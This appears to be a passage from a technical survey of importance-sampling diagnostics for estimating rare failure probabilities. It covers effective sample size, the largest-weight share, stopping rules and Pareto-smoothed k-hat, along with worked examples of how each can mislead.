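T = the minimum, over t between 0 and 1, of the product of 1/(1 − t + t·zᵢ/m) over all samples,

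and rejects m if T is at most 0.05. The confidence bound is the largest m that the test rejects. Wang and Zhao conjectured in 2003 that T is valid at every sample size, and Zhu and Duchi prove it. With one sample the bound is the same as Markov's. With 1000 equal terms it is 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.997 times the estimate. They also extend the exact binomial test to non-negative data and show that, unlike T, this extension has the best possible power against small violations in large samples.

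If a regulator sets a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, a lower bound above 10⁻⁷ is enough to reject a system, but approving one requires an upper bound below 10⁻⁷. Markov's inequality limits how often importance sampling overestimates the failure rate by a factor of at least 20, but no similar inequality limits how often it underestimates the rate by that much.

### A failure region that the run never reaches

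Suppose a system can fail in region A or region B, and fails nine times as often in B. The proposal q samples A in the same proportions as p, but lands in B with probability only 10⁻⁵. Every sample from A then has a weight of almost exactly 0.1μ. If q also keeps p's proportions within B, every sample from B has a weight of 0.9μ/10⁻⁵ = 90,000μ.

A run of 1000 samples misses B with probability

(1 − 10⁻⁵)^1000 = 0.99.

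In such a run every sample fails and all the weights are equal. The estimate is a tenth of the true value, and its estimated standard error is zero. Any statistic that measures unevenness in the weights takes its best possible value. The true standard error is 9μ, almost entirely because about one run in a hundred reaches B and returns about 90μ. Repeating the run does not help much, because with probability 0.90 ten runs all miss B and give the same wrong estimate.

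The main sample-size rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis gives 23,000 samples here, but 80% of runs of that size miss B. Computing that number also requires knowing about B.

The average weight is a poor check for whether a run has missed B. Exact weights average 1 under a q that covers all of p, but even if q also sampled the non-failures, missing B would lower the average by only 0.9μ. For μ = 10⁻⁶ that is less than one part in a million, far too little to see in 1000 samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample to their own diagnostic. In it, q is uniform over many points and p puts just over half of its probability on one of them, so every weight is 1/2 until a run draws that point.

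A run of 1000 samples from q has a 5% chance of missing a set that has probability 0.003 under q, and a larger chance of missing any less probable set. If the user has no other information about where the system fails, such a set could consist entirely of failures. An upper bound with 95% coverage has to allow for this possibility whatever the run looks like, and the set can have a large probability under p.

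### When a large variance does no harm

In the results above, a run looks better than it is. Bai, Huang, Lam and Zhao, in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that a good proposal can also look bad, because failures too improbable to matter can inflate the variance.

In a version of their simplest example, x is standard normal under p and the system fails if x is above 5 or below −10. The proposal q moves the mean to 5. Failures below −10 make up less than one part in 10¹⁶ of μ, and q produces one in about 3×10⁵⁰ samples. Such a sample would have so large a weight that the possibility of drawing one raises the true standard error at N = 1000 to about 16 million times μ. Without the region below −10, the relative standard error is 7.5%, which accurately describes the error in any run that will be done in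 practice.

Infinite variance can be harmless. Beh and colleagues study failures beyond a threshold under a normal p, using the normal q with the smallest divergence D, which is the proposal the popular cross-entropy method tries to find. As failures become rarer, D approaches 0.42, so the estimate converges however slowly N grows. Yet the weights have hardly any finite moments beyond the first, so k approaches 1, and it is already about 0.96 at μ = 10⁻⁶. For very small μ and N = 1000, however, the typical largest weight is only about 5μ, and 1.7% of μ lies beyond it. In runs without a larger weight, the normal interval typically goes from 0.93μ to 1.04μ. Under an exact Pareto distribution with k = 0.96, three quarters of μ would lie beyond the typical largest weight. The difference arises because the normal proposal's weights behave like a heavy power law only at values far larger than any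 run reaches.

Bai and colleagues therefore propose a criterion called probabilistic efficiency, which asks directly whether the estimate is likely to be close to μ at a moderate sample size. "Moderate" means that N grows more slowly than any power of 1/μ as failures become rarer. Let B be the part of the failure event that the proposal neglects, with probability μ_B under p and q_B under q. The criterion holds if

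- μ_B/μ tends to zero,
- q is efficient, in the usual variance sense, for the rest of the failure event,
- N·q_B tends to zero, so that a run almost never reaches B.

If V is the relative variance of a single term for the rest of the event, the relative error is at most

√( V/(N·(ε − N·q_B)) ) + μ_B/μ

with probability at least 1 − ε. Here a larger sample can do damage, because it makes a hit in B more likely. They prove that the normal interval also has at least its stated coverage in the limit, provided that N is large enough for the rest of the event but still moderate.

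Their experiments support the argument. One estimates the chance that a ten-step random walk crosses a level, which it can do at any of the ten steps. In the setting where a crossing is rarest, a proposal aimed only at the most probable crossing gives (9.15 ± 0.52)×10⁻⁸, and a mixture aimed at all ten gives (9.23 ± 1.12)×10⁻⁸, an interval about twice as wide. In the digit-recognition experiment, finding the 100 most probable ways to fail took a week, but estimates based on one of them hardly differed from estimates based on 41. Both sets of estimates also agreed with plain simulation at the noise levels where plain simulation produced failures.

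The random walk shows how much depends on the first condition. Crossings outside the half-space around the most probable one account for 15% to 26% of μ, which is not negligible. The proposal works because about 0.4% to 1.4% of its samples reach them. In the digit experiment, the search finds ways to fail in order of decreasing probability density, so each one left out has a lower density at its nearest point than those already found. Their combined probability could still be large, and the researchers believe that there are many more than 100 ways to fail.

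The criterion also has a weak form, which requires only that the relative error stay below 100%. An estimate at a tenth of the truth satisfies it. The unseen-region example meets the other two conditions, because q is perfect on A and N·q_B is only 0.01. It differs from the harmless normal example in the ratio μ_B/μ, which is 0.9 in the unseen-region example and less than 10⁻¹⁶ in the normal one. A run that misses B contains no information about this ratio. Bai and colleagues offer their criterion as a complement to the variance, for problems where finding every important region is infeasible, and they warn of the risk of underestimation. Using it safely requires an argument from outside the run, such as a proof about the shape of the failure region, that whatever q neglects contributes little to μ.

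## Effective sample size and the largest weight

The most common diagnostic for importance sampling is the effective sample size,

ESS = (w₁ + … + w_N)² / (w₁² + … + w_N²).

The effective sample size equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when all but one are zero. Users interpret it as the number of draws from p that would be as informative as the N weighted samples. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) estimates that thousands of publications use it, and shows that the formula is only loosely connected to this interpretation. When estimating a failure probability, the formula can give a value that is far too low or far too high. Using only the failing samples in the formula fixes this, but the result is then the estimated standard error in another form.

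### From a ratio of variances to a formula

Augustine Kong defined the ESS in a technical report of 1992. Let h(x) be the quantity whose average μ we want. For a failure probability, h is 1 for failures and 0 otherwise. Kong compared the self-normalized estimate μ̃ with a plain average of N draws from p:

ESS = N · Var(plain average) / Var(μ̃).

Users rarely know either variance, and *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that approximating them is usually harder than the original problem. Elvira and colleagues reconstruct the approximations that lead from this ratio to the formula. In the notation used here, with E_p and E_q for averages under p and q, they are:

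1. Ignore the bias of μ̃ and use its variance in place of its mean squared error.
2. Replace the ratio of sums in μ̃ by a linear approximation (the delta method), which gives Var(μ̃) ≈ E_p[w·(h−μ)²]/N.
3. Treat w and (h−μ)² as uncorrelated under p, so that E_p[w·(h−μ)²] ≈ E_p[w]·Var_p(h). The variance of h then cancels, leaving N/E_p[w].
4. Rewrite E_p[w] as E_q[w²], which is 1 + Var_q(w) if the weights average 1. If they do not, divide by the square of their average.
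5. Replace the averages under q by averages over the run.

Kong's report carries the derivation only as far as N/(1 + Var_q(w)). Elvira and colleagues searched for a published article containing the rest of the derivation and found only a 2010 blog post by Robert. Kong, Liu and Wong acknowledged in 1994 that the approximation's error is not guaranteed to be small. They liked the result because it does not depend on h, the function being averaged, so the same value can be used for every h.

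The variance of the weights is also the chi-square divergence between p and q, a measure of their mismatch over the whole space:

χ²(p, q) = E_q[w²] − 1, so ESS/N ≈ 1/(1 + χ²).

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, shows that the divergence computed from N normalized weights is at most N − 1, which occurs when one weight makes up the whole total. With 1000 samples, the computed divergence therefore cannot reach 8000, even if that is the true value. This bound is why the effective sample size formula never falls below 1. The ratio it approximates has no such limit and is zero when the variance is infinite, so Elvira and colleagues call the formula's failure to detect infinite variance a major defect.

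The formula's upper limit of N is wrong too, because a good proposal can give a more accurate estimate than direct sampling from p. In one of their examples, p is standard normal, q is a wider normal and the aim is to estimate the mean. The true ESS exceeds N over much of the range they tried, but the formula can't give a value above N. When they shifted the centre of q instead, the formula overestimated the ESS in every case, and the error grew with the shift. A high or low value from the formula is therefore not proof of a good or bad estimate.

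### Weights that do not enter the estimate

For a failure probability we can work out exactly what the third approximation does. Let m_F be the average weight of failures drawn from p, and m_S the average weight of non-failures drawn from p. After the linear approximation, the variance ratio gives

ESS = N / [(1−μ)·m_F + μ·m_S],

but the formula estimates

N / [μ·m_F + (1−μ)·m_S].

The formula swaps the two coefficients in the variance. If μ = 10⁻⁶, the variance depends almost entirely on the failures unless m_S is very large, but the formula gives the non-failures a weight of 0.999999.

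Elvira and colleagues give an example in which p and q are both standard normal and failure means a distance from zero above some threshold. All weights equal 1, so the ESS is N however high the threshold is. At a threshold of 4.9, the failure probability μ is about 10⁻⁶, far too small to estimate with 1000 samples. The definition of ESS is at fault as well as the formula, because Kong's ratio uses plain simulation as its baseline.

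The ESS can also understate an estimate's accuracy. Aditri (2026), in *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification*, estimates the daily loss that a stock fund exceeds with probability 1%. The nominal model is a normal distribution, and the proposal moves its centre to about that loss. The average ESS over all weights was 154, and it fell to 91 for a loss exceeded with probability 0.5%. These values are low for Aditri's example budget of 10,000 samples, but the large weights belong to days with small losses or gains, which contribute zero to the estimate. For the 1% loss, a direct calculation gives the estimated tail probability a relative standard error of 1.6%, which plain simulation would need about 370,000 samples to match.

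The reported ESS is the same for all three true distributions in the experiment because the weights depend only on the proposal q and the nominal model. The ESS therefore can't show how well q fits the true, heavier-tailed losses, although Aditri interprets its decline as a sign that this fit is getting worse. The estimates of the loss were too low in every setting, by up to 17%, and no diagnostic computed from these weights alone could have detected the error.

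### Counting only the failures

The natural repair is to put the weighted failure terms z in place of the weights:

in-event ESS = (z₁ + … + z_N)² / (z₁² + … + z_N²).

Elvira and colleagues propose a version for any h, which multiplies each weight by |h|. Agarwal, Vats and Elvira (2021), in *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling*, credit the same formula to Owen. The in-event ESS is at most the number of failures in the run, and equals that number when the failures all have equal weights. Its population value is N·r/(1 + χ²), where r is the probability that a sample from q fails and χ² is now the mismatch within the failure region, as in the variance formula of Yang and colleagues. For Aditri's two losses it is about 2,700 and 2,500, so it changes little for the rarer loss.

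Now take the standard error s/√N, square it and divide by μ̂². Since s² is the average of z² minus μ̂², and Nμ̂ is the sum of the terms,

s²/(Nμ̂²) = (z₁² + … + z_N²)/(z₁ + … + z_N)² − 1/N

= 1/(in-event ESS) − 1/N.

This identity is exact and requires no assumption about the weights. Given N, the in-event ESS determines the relative standard error, and vice versa. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) interprets the square root of 1/ESS − 1/N as the Euclidean distance between the normalized weights and equal weights of 1/N. When applied to the terms z, this distance is the relative standard error.

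The self-normalized estimate has a similar identity. Its usual squared relative standard error is

(1−μ̃)² · [1/(in-event ESS) + 1/(ESS of the non-failures)].

For a rare event, N samples reach Owen's lower bound of about 2/√N when they are divided equally between failures and non-failures and the weights are equal within each group.

Reliability engineers often stop a simulation when the estimated coefficient of variation (relative standard error) of μ̂ falls below a chosen limit δ. By the identity, this happens when the in-event ESS reaches 1/(δ² + 1/N), which is a little under 400 for δ = 5% and large N. The rule does not check whether the estimated standard error is accurate, so a run that is missing the large weights will stop too early.

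In the shifted-exponential example with λ = 4 and N = 1000, the population value of both kinds of ESS is zero, because the weights have infinite variance and every sample fails. Yet the median ESS computed from the samples is near 100 over all runs, and the ESS is about 177 in the 37% of runs with no weight above the typical largest. In runs of the same kind with a million samples, it is about 7,500. Because the ESS grows with the number of samples, it will eventually pass any fixed threshold. Under the 5% rule, a run without an unusually large weight can stop at about 3,400 samples, when its estimate is typically 13%, or three estimated standard errors, too low.

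Stopping rules also favor runs without large weights, because a large weight keeps the simulation going. *Annealed Importance Sampling* rightly advises distrusting an estimate when the ESS is very small, but notes that the sample variance of the weights can be small even when the estimates are "wildly inaccurate", so a large ESS does not establish that an estimate is accurate.

### The largest weight and the entropy family

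The simplest alternative is m, the largest weight's share of the total. Its inverse, 1/m, also runs from 1 to N and is one of the alternatives that grew out of *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (2016). For a failure probability, one should again use the terms z, so that m is the fraction by which the estimate would fall without the failure that has the largest term. The in-event ESS always lies between 1/m and 1/m².

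The largest share is the diagnostic that Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest in place of the estimated variance. For exact Pareto weights, the formulas from the exponential example show what it implies. The typical largest weight makes up a share (1−k)·N^(−(1−k)) of Nμ, and the part of μ beyond it is N^(−(1−k)). Hence

missing share of μ = (typical largest share)/(1−k).

If the largest weight's share is typically 4%, then 16% of μ is missing when k = 0.75 and 40% when k = 0.9. Interpreting the largest share therefore requires an estimate of k. The relation holds only if the unseen weights follow the same power law as the observed ones.

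Perplexity is the exponential of the entropy of the normalized weights w̄ᵢ (each weight divided by the total), that is, exp(−Σ w̄ᵢ·ln w̄ᵢ). It reacts less to a single large weight than the ESS does. Martino and Elvira place all these measures in one family, which comes from the Rényi entropies and which Huggins and Roy had studied independently:

ESS_β = (Σ w̄ᵢ^β)^(1/(1−β)).

The formula gives the usual ESS at β = 2, and it tends to perplexity as β approaches 1 and to 1/m as β grows. At β = 0 it counts the non-zero weights, which are the failures when the formula is applied to the terms z. The value never increases with β, so a larger β is more cautious. In simulations of two scenarios, Martino and Elvira found that values of β above 2 came closest to Kong's variance ratio.

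The table applies three members of the family to three runs of 1000 samples each. Two runs come from the exponential example, one with no weight above 44μ and one with an additional weight of 250μ. The third comes from the unseen-region example, and none of its samples fell in the region that contains 90% of μ. Every sample in all three runs fails, so w and z give the same results.

| Run | Estimate | ESS | Perplexity | 1/largest share |
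|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 4, no weight above 44μ | 0.82μ | 177 | 502 | 27 |
| λ = 4, with a weight of 250μ | 1.07μ | 17 | 203 | 4 |
| Most of the failure region missed | 0.10μ | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

Every column ranks the runs in the reverse order of their accuracy.

The last row would be the same for any β. Martino and Elvira list five conditions for a useful measure. It must ignore the order of the weights, take its maximum N when the weights are equal and its minimum 1 when one weight holds the entire total, reach these extremes nowhere else, and grow in proportion when one repeats the list of weights. The perfect scores in the last row follow from the condition on the maximum. Martino and Elvira acknowledge that nearly equal weights also occur in "catastrophic scenarios", such as when all samples lie in a flat tail of the target. Ecologists use the same formulas to measure the diversity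 of species in a sample, where a species that nobody caught likewise adds nothing.

### Counting distinct proposals

Two samples can have equal weights whether they lie side by side or far apart, and every measure so far ignores the difference. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, use the locations as well. Their effective number of proposals (ENP) is for methods that draw from several proposals at once and move them between rounds. In its simplest form,

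ENP = 1 / Σ vₙ²·ρₙ,

where vₙ is the share of the total weight that comes from proposal n, and ρₙ measures how far its samples overlap with those of the others. To find ρₙ, they take each sample from proposal n and divide the weight near it from all proposals by the weight near it from proposal n alone, then average these ratios. (They also cap ρₙ at 1/vₙ.) If five proposals have equal shares and no overlap, every ρₙ is 1 and the ENP is 5. If all five sit in the same place, every ρₙ is 5 and the ENP is 1.

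Mousavi and Elvira tested the measure on a target with five peaks. With one proposal on each peak, the ESS was 79% of the sample size and the ENP was 5.0. With all five on the same peak, the samples missed the other four peaks. The ESS was still 73%, but the ENP fell to 1.0. Six proposals in two groups of three gave an ENP of 2.0.

This is useful information that the weights alone do not contain. But the ENP counts the regions that the proposals cover, not those where p has probability or where the system fails. An ENP of 1 is expected when there is only one failure region. Five well-separated proposals give an ENP of 5 even if a sixth region that they miss contributes most of μ.

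In another experiment, Mousavi and Elvira started 50 proposals on the same peak and relocated 40% of them whenever the ENP fell below 2.5. After 40 rounds, the proposals had reached 4.9 of the five peaks on average, compared with 3.6 without relocation, and the mean squared error had fallen from 46 to 2.9. A rule based on the ESS reached 4.75 peaks with an error of 13, but it triggered an average of 22 relocations per run, compared with about one for the ENP rule. The relocations drew some new positions uniformly from a square known to contain the target. The ENP determined when to search, but finding the other peaks depended on that outside knowledge, which is much harder to supply for traffic scenes or texts.

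### A stopping rule with a coverage theorem

Agarwal and colleagues estimate both variances in Kong's ratio from the run, without assuming that the weights are uncorrelated with the quantity of interest. For several quantities at once, they replace the variances with determinants of covariance matrices. The required number of samples then depends on which quantities are estimated. In a model of how long fish can swim against a rising current, estimating its five parameters took about 12,100 samples, while estimating four mean endurance times with the same proposal and tolerance took about 15,900.

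For a single quantity, their rule stops when the width of the 95% normal interval is at most ε times the standard deviation of h under p. Equivalently, the estimated ESS must reach 15.4/ε², or about 6,100 for ε = 0.05. They prove that, if the variance is finite, the interval's coverage at the stopping time approaches 95% as ε tends to zero. The rule also requires a minimum number of samples so that unstable early estimates cannot end the run.

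With a fixed ε, this criterion is far too lenient for rare events. The standard deviation of a failure indicator is about √μ, so at μ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.05 the criterion allows an interval 50 times as wide as μ. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that plain simulation may be the wrong baseline for rare events and say the criterion can be adapted. Their theorem allows any consistently estimated quantity in place of the standard deviation. Using μ̂ limits the relative standard error, which is the engineers' rule. The theorem therefore proves that the engineers' rule works as the tolerance approaches zero, but it doesn't establish how small the tolerance must be for a particular problem.

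They also remark that, if the variance is infinite, the ratio ESS/N should eventually fall towards zero. Plotting this ratio against N requires no extra samples and gives more information than the final value alone. In the exponential example, the ratio falls from about 0.18 at 1000 samples to 0.0075 at a million, in runs without an unusually large weight. It also drops in the log-normal example with σ = 3, from about 0.02 to 0.001 over the same range, even though the variance there is finite, so a fall does not prove that the variance is infinite. In both cases, the falling ratio shows that the standard error has not yet settled. In the unseen-region example, the ratio stays at 1 until a sample first lands in the missing region, which takes 100,000 samples on average.

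## The Pareto tail index of the weights

The largest weight's share of the total shows how much of μ is missing only if one also knows the tail index k. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, provides a way to estimate k from the largest weights of a run. It relies on a theorem that Pickands proved in 1975. For most textbook distributions, the amount by which a value exceeds a high threshold u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution,

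P(excess > y) = (1 + k·y/σ)^(−1/k),

where σ sets the scale and k is the tail index. When k is negative, the distribution has an upper limit.

### Tests for infinite variance

Koopman and colleagues used this theorem to check Geweke's condition. They fit the distribution to the weights above a threshold by maximum likelihood, then tested whether k exceeds 1/2 with Wald, score and likelihood-ratio tests. The null hypothesis is that the variance is finite, so the user keeps the proposal unless there is strong evidence that the variance is infinite.

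Their first experiment uses a standard normal p and a narrower normal q with the same mean. When q has a quarter of p's variance, k = 0.75. With 10,000 draws, the likelihood-ratio test rejected finite variance in 76% of repetitions when the fit used the 1000 largest weights, but in only 34% when it used the 100 largest. Using more weights causes a different error, because the Pareto shape does not fit the middle of the distribution. When k was exactly 1/2 and the fit used half of 100,000 weights, the test rejected in 99% of repetitions instead of the intended 5%.

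(Koopman and colleagues call the Wald test the most powerful, but their formula for it seems to contain an error. It divides by the standard error of the scale σ where that of k belongs, so the result depends on the units of the weights. This would explain why the test never rejected in the 100-weight case.)

In a second experiment, p is a Student-t distribution and q is a normal of similar width. The variance of the weights is then always infinite, and no moment above the first exists. With 20 degrees of freedom, 100,000 draws and a fit to the largest 1%, the score and likelihood-ratio tests almost never rejected finite variance, because the two densities differ seriously only too far into the tails for the sample to show it. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that the variance is finite. An older test by Monahan makes infinite variance the null hypothesis, so a user needs evidence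 against it before relying on a normal interval.

Koopman and colleagues' main application is a model of 5,693 daily returns of the S&P 500 index, in which volatility varies randomly from day to day. Computing the likelihood requires averaging over one unknown volatility per day, which econometricians commonly do by importance sampling. With normally distributed returns, the likelihood-ratio statistic from the largest 10% of weights was 2,756, against a critical value of 2.69. The model passed the test with Student-t returns. It also passed with normal returns when they used only a seventh of the data, which leaves far fewer volatilities to average over.

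### Pareto smoothing step by step

Vehtari and colleagues use the same kind of fit to estimate k, and they use this estimate, called k-hat, as a diagnostic. They also replace the largest weights with values from the fitted distribution. The procedure they published in 2024 is as follows.

1. Sort the N weights and take the M largest, where M = min(0.2N, 3√N). For N = 1000, M is about 95.
2. Set the threshold u to the largest of the remaining weights.
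3. Fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the M excesses over u, using a fast approximate Bayesian method by Zhang and Stephens. Then pull the fitted k towards 0.5, as if ten more tail observations had pointed to that value: k-hat = (M·k + 5)/(M + 10).
4. Replace the j-th smallest of the M weights by u + (σ/k)·[(1 − (j − ½)/M)^(−k) − 1], with the fitted values of σ and k. If this exceeds the largest raw weight, use the largest raw weight instead.
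5. Warn the user if k-hat is above 0.7.

The formula in step 4 approximates the expected order statistics, which are the average values of the smallest draw, the second smallest and so on in a sample of M draws from the fitted distribution. The square root in step 1 makes the tail a smaller fraction of the sample as N grows, which is necessary for a consistent estimate of k.

### Thresholds and the minimum sample size

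A threshold of 0.5 is the natural starting point, because the variance is infinite from there on. Vehtari and colleagues consider it too strict for smoothed weights. Replacing the largest weights gives the estimate a finite variance for every k below 1, at the price of some bias, so what matters is how many samples a small error takes. For k clearly above 1/2, they show that the error of the smoothed estimate shrinks roughly like N^(−(1−k)). Setting this to 10% gives their minimum sample size:

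N^(−(1−k)) = 1/10, so N = 10^(1/(1−k)).

They describe the constant 10 as an ad hoc choice that worked in their experiments. In an exact Pareto tail, the constant determines how much of μ lies beyond the typical largest weight. That share is N^(−(1−k)), as in the shifted-exponential example, and the minimum sample size is the N at which it equals a tenth. For k = 0.75 the minimum is 10,000. At that size the typical largest weight is 0.25·10,000^0.75·μ = 250μ, and the share beyond it is 10,000^(−0.25) = 0.1. The 1000 samples in the earlier calculations were too few by a factor of ten. Reducing the share to 1% requires squaring the minimum sample size, which raises it from about 2,200 to 4.6 million at k = 0.7.

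Solving the same equation for k gives a threshold that depends on the sample size,

k-hat < 1 − 1/log₁₀(N).

This threshold is 0.5 for 100 samples, 0.67 for 1000, 0.75 for 10,000 and 0.8 for 100,000. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses the smaller of this value and 0.7, so its threshold is 0.7 above about 2,200 samples.

Although more samples would allow a higher k, there are two reasons to keep the limit at 0.7. First, the minimum sample size rises quickly, to 10⁵ at k = 0.8 and 10¹⁰ at k = 0.9. Second, the standard error stops being a good measure of the error. Vehtari and colleagues find that above about 0.7, the bias of the smoothed estimate exceeds its random variation at any sample size, and a standard error does not include bias.

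The exponential example shows this. The values in the table are for a fit that recovers the true k and σ, without capping the replacements at the largest raw weight. The last two columns are relative to μ.

| k | Minimum sample size | Increase in N that halves the error | Shortfall after smoothing, N = 1000 | Reported standard error, N = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 5 times | 1.0% | 3.5% |
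| 0.7 | 2,200 | 10 times | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| 0.75 | 10⁴ | 16 times | 10% | 9.2% |
| 0.8 | 10⁵ | 32 times | 17% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 10¹⁰ | 1,000 times | 41% | 11% |

The shortfall becomes larger than the standard error as k rises from 0.7 to 0.75. More samples reduce both at nearly the same rate. With a million samples and k = 0.75, the shortfall is 1.9% and the standard error is 1.7%.

For k = 0.75, the minimum sample size is much more cautious than the 5 samples from the headline rule of Chatterjee and Diaconis.

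### What smoothing does to the estimate

Smoothing mainly removes overestimates. With the true k and σ, the largest replacement weight in the exponential example is (1−k)·(2N)^k·μ, which one weight in 2N exceeds. For k = 0.75 and N = 1000, this is 75μ. In the run with a single weight of 250μ, smoothing therefore lowers the estimate from 1.07μ to about 0.90μ and the standard error from 0.25μ to 0.09μ.

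Smoothing can do little for the roughly 60% of runs that have no weight above 44μ, because no replacement weight may exceed the largest raw weight. In these runs it raises the estimate from about 0.82μ to at most 0.87μ, and the standard error from 0.056μ to at most 0.07μ. Runs with and without a large weight therefore end up with similar estimates, all too low. Smoothing reduces the squared error, but it replaces the unbiased μ̂ with a steadier value that is usually below μ, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to avoid understating a failure probability.

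For exponential pairs with λ from 1.3 to 10, Vehtari and colleagues compared the raw weights, the smoothed weights and an older truncation method by Ionides that caps every weight at √N times the average weight. Over 1000 simulations per setting, the smoothed estimate always had a smaller root mean squared error than the raw one. Truncation did slightly better than smoothing only at λ = 2 and intermediate sample sizes. It had a larger bias, so its standard errors became too small from k = 0.5, compared with 0.7 for smoothing.

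They then tested the standard errors of the smoothed estimates on leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how well a statistical model predicts each data point when fitted to the others. Refitting the model for every point is slow, so statisticians reweight a single fit instead. The test used models that predict the levels of 105 proteins in breast tumours, and they refitted these models to get the correct answers for comparison. The standard errors were accurate when k-hat was below 0.7 but not when it was above. The number of cases above 0.7 fell from 352 with normal errors in the models to 53 with Student-t errors, which make outliers less influential.

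The documentation of Stan, a software package for Bayesian statistics, includes an example of estimating the mean of a Student-t distribution with 1.5 degrees of freedom from draws, for which k is 2/3. Smoothing reduces the reported standard error from 0.13 to 0.10. The biases from the two tails largely cancel because this distribution is symmetric, but importance weights have only an upper tail, so nothing offsets the bias there.

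In *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo*, Tan, Walker and Everitt (2026) found only minimal benefits from smoothing. Sequential Monte Carlo moves the samples from q to p through a series of intermediate distributions, and those short steps already reduce the variance far more than smoothing does.

### Fitting the failures, not all the weights

Vehtari and colleagues mostly fit k-hat to all the weights, because the self-normalized estimate divides by their sum. For the average of a particular quantity h, they recommend fitting a separate k-hat to h times the weight. For a failure probability, these products are the weighted failure terms z, and a k-hat fitted to all the weights instead can make the estimate look either more or less reliable than it is.

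In Aditri's example with the 1% loss, the weights over all samples are log-normal. A fit to the largest 300 of 10,000 weights gives a k-hat of about 0.75, which is above the threshold. But the failing samples have bounded weights, and the estimate is precise.

The opposite error, missing a heavy tail, is more dangerous. Suppose half of the samples come from p restricted to non-failures, and the other half from the shifted exponential with λ = 4. Every non-failure then has a weight of almost exactly 2. If μ = 10⁻⁶, the failures have weights of at most about 10⁻⁴ in a typical run of 1000 samples. The 95 largest weights therefore all belong to non-failures and are equal. The fit shows no tail, although the terms in the estimate have k = 0.75.

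If a run contains n failures whose weights follow a Pareto distribution, the share of μ beyond their typical largest weight is n^(−(1−k)), regardless of the total sample size N. The minimum sample size therefore applies to n, and n should also replace N in the rules for M and the threshold. For example, a run of 100,000 samples with 200 failures has a threshold of 0.57 instead of 0.7. If the fit uses all N terms and failures are scarce, the M largest terms include zeros, and the generalized Pareto distribution does not describe a mixture of zeros and positive weights.

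With very few failures, k-hat reflects the adjustment in step 3 more than the weights. Twenty failures leave M = 4 tail points, so the ten imaginary observations at 0.5 outnumber the real ones. A fitted k of 1.0 becomes a k-hat of 0.64, which is acceptable under the fixed threshold of 0.7. The sample-size-dependent threshold is 0.23 for n = 20, so it prevents this mistake.

For the self-normalized estimate, the larger of the two k-hat values is the one to use, because either sum can make the ratio unreliable. Vehtari and colleagues advise against smoothing the products, because smoothing the numerator and denominator separately adds bias. This objection does not apply to the plain estimate, which has no denominator.

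### The sampling error of k-hat

A fit to M tail points is noisy. By the asymptotic formula that Koopman and colleagues use, the standard error of the fitted k is about

(1 + k)/√M.

For k = 0.75 and N = 1000, the error is 1.75/√95 = 0.18. Because M grows like √N, the error shrinks only like N^(−1/4), to 0.10 at 10,000 samples and 0.03 at a million.

The minimum sample size is very sensitive to this error. A k-hat one standard error below 0.75 is 0.57, which gives a minimum of about 210 samples, while one standard error above is 0.93, which gives 2×10¹⁴. About a third of runs with 1000 samples have a k-hat below the threshold of 0.67 and pass, although the correct minimum is 10,000.

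Whether a run passes depends partly on whether it drew any very large weights. In the 37% of runs with no weight above 44μ, the fitted k averages about 0.62 instead of 0.75, so most of them pass even though their normal intervals typically miss μ. At this sample size, a k-hat just under the threshold is therefore little reassurance, though a value far above it gives a much clearer result.

### Heavy tails within the range of a run

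By definition, k describes weights larger than any in a run, but Vehtari and colleagues argue that k-hat is useful because it measures how the weights behave over the range that the run has reached. If the weights grow like Pareto weights with k = 0.7 over that range, the average behaves as it would for k = 0.7, even if the weights have finite variance.

One of their examples has a standard normal p and a normal q with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.8. The exact tail index is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the variance is finite. Yet k-hat was 0.66 with 100 draws and stayed there as the sample grew. A direct calculation also shows the weights growing like those of a Pareto distribution with k = 0.66 between the level that one draw in 740 exceeds and the level that one in 32,000 exceeds. The index of 0.36 applies only much further out in the tail.

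Two similar pairs of Student-t distributions also began with a k-hat of about 0.65 at 100 draws. In larger samples, as the growth of the weights levelled off, it fell to 0.47 for the pair with about 20 degrees of freedom and to −0.28 for the pair with 7 and 8. The weights of the last pair keep growing very slowly, with an exact k of 1/8, although Vehtari and colleagues call them bounded. The smoothed estimate had the smallest error in almost all of these cases, but for the Student-t pairs the raw estimate became about as accurate as the sample grew.

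Their main experiment uses a normal p and a Student-t proposal in up to 1024 dimensions. Because the weights are bounded, an exact analysis would give a negative k in every dimension, but k-hat rose from below zero to above 1 as the dimension increased. The actual error fell somewhat faster with N than predicted from k-hat, so the diagnostic was conservative here.

The log-normal weights with σ = 3 fit the same pattern. All their moments are finite, but the calculated k-hat is about 1.1 for 1000 samples and 0.8 for a million. An exact Pareto tail with k = 0.8 would have 6% of μ beyond the typical largest of a million weights, and the true share for the log-normal weights is 4%. The proposal that Beh and colleagues study is the reverse case. Its exact k approaches 1, but in a run of 1000 samples, k-hat is typically well below 0.5 for the failing samples, and the estimate is good.

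An estimate can be imprecise even when k-hat is low. If q is a normal distribution far wider than p, only a few draws land where p has much probability, so the ESS is small. But the weights are bounded, and Tan and colleagues note that k-hat is then negative. The standard error is large in this case, but it is reliable.

The reliance on observed weights is also the main weakness of k-hat. In the talk *Pareto-k̂ as practical pre-asymptotic diagnostic of Monte Carlo estimates*, Vehtari stresses that we can base estimates only on what we have observed. The example is a Student-t distribution with half a degree of freedom, cut off at 8000 in both directions. All its moments are finite, but only about one draw in 140 reaches the cut-off, so a short run looks like one from the distribution without the cut-off, and k-hat gives a false alarm. If a tail looks light in the observed range but turns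 heavy beyond it, k-hat misses the problem.

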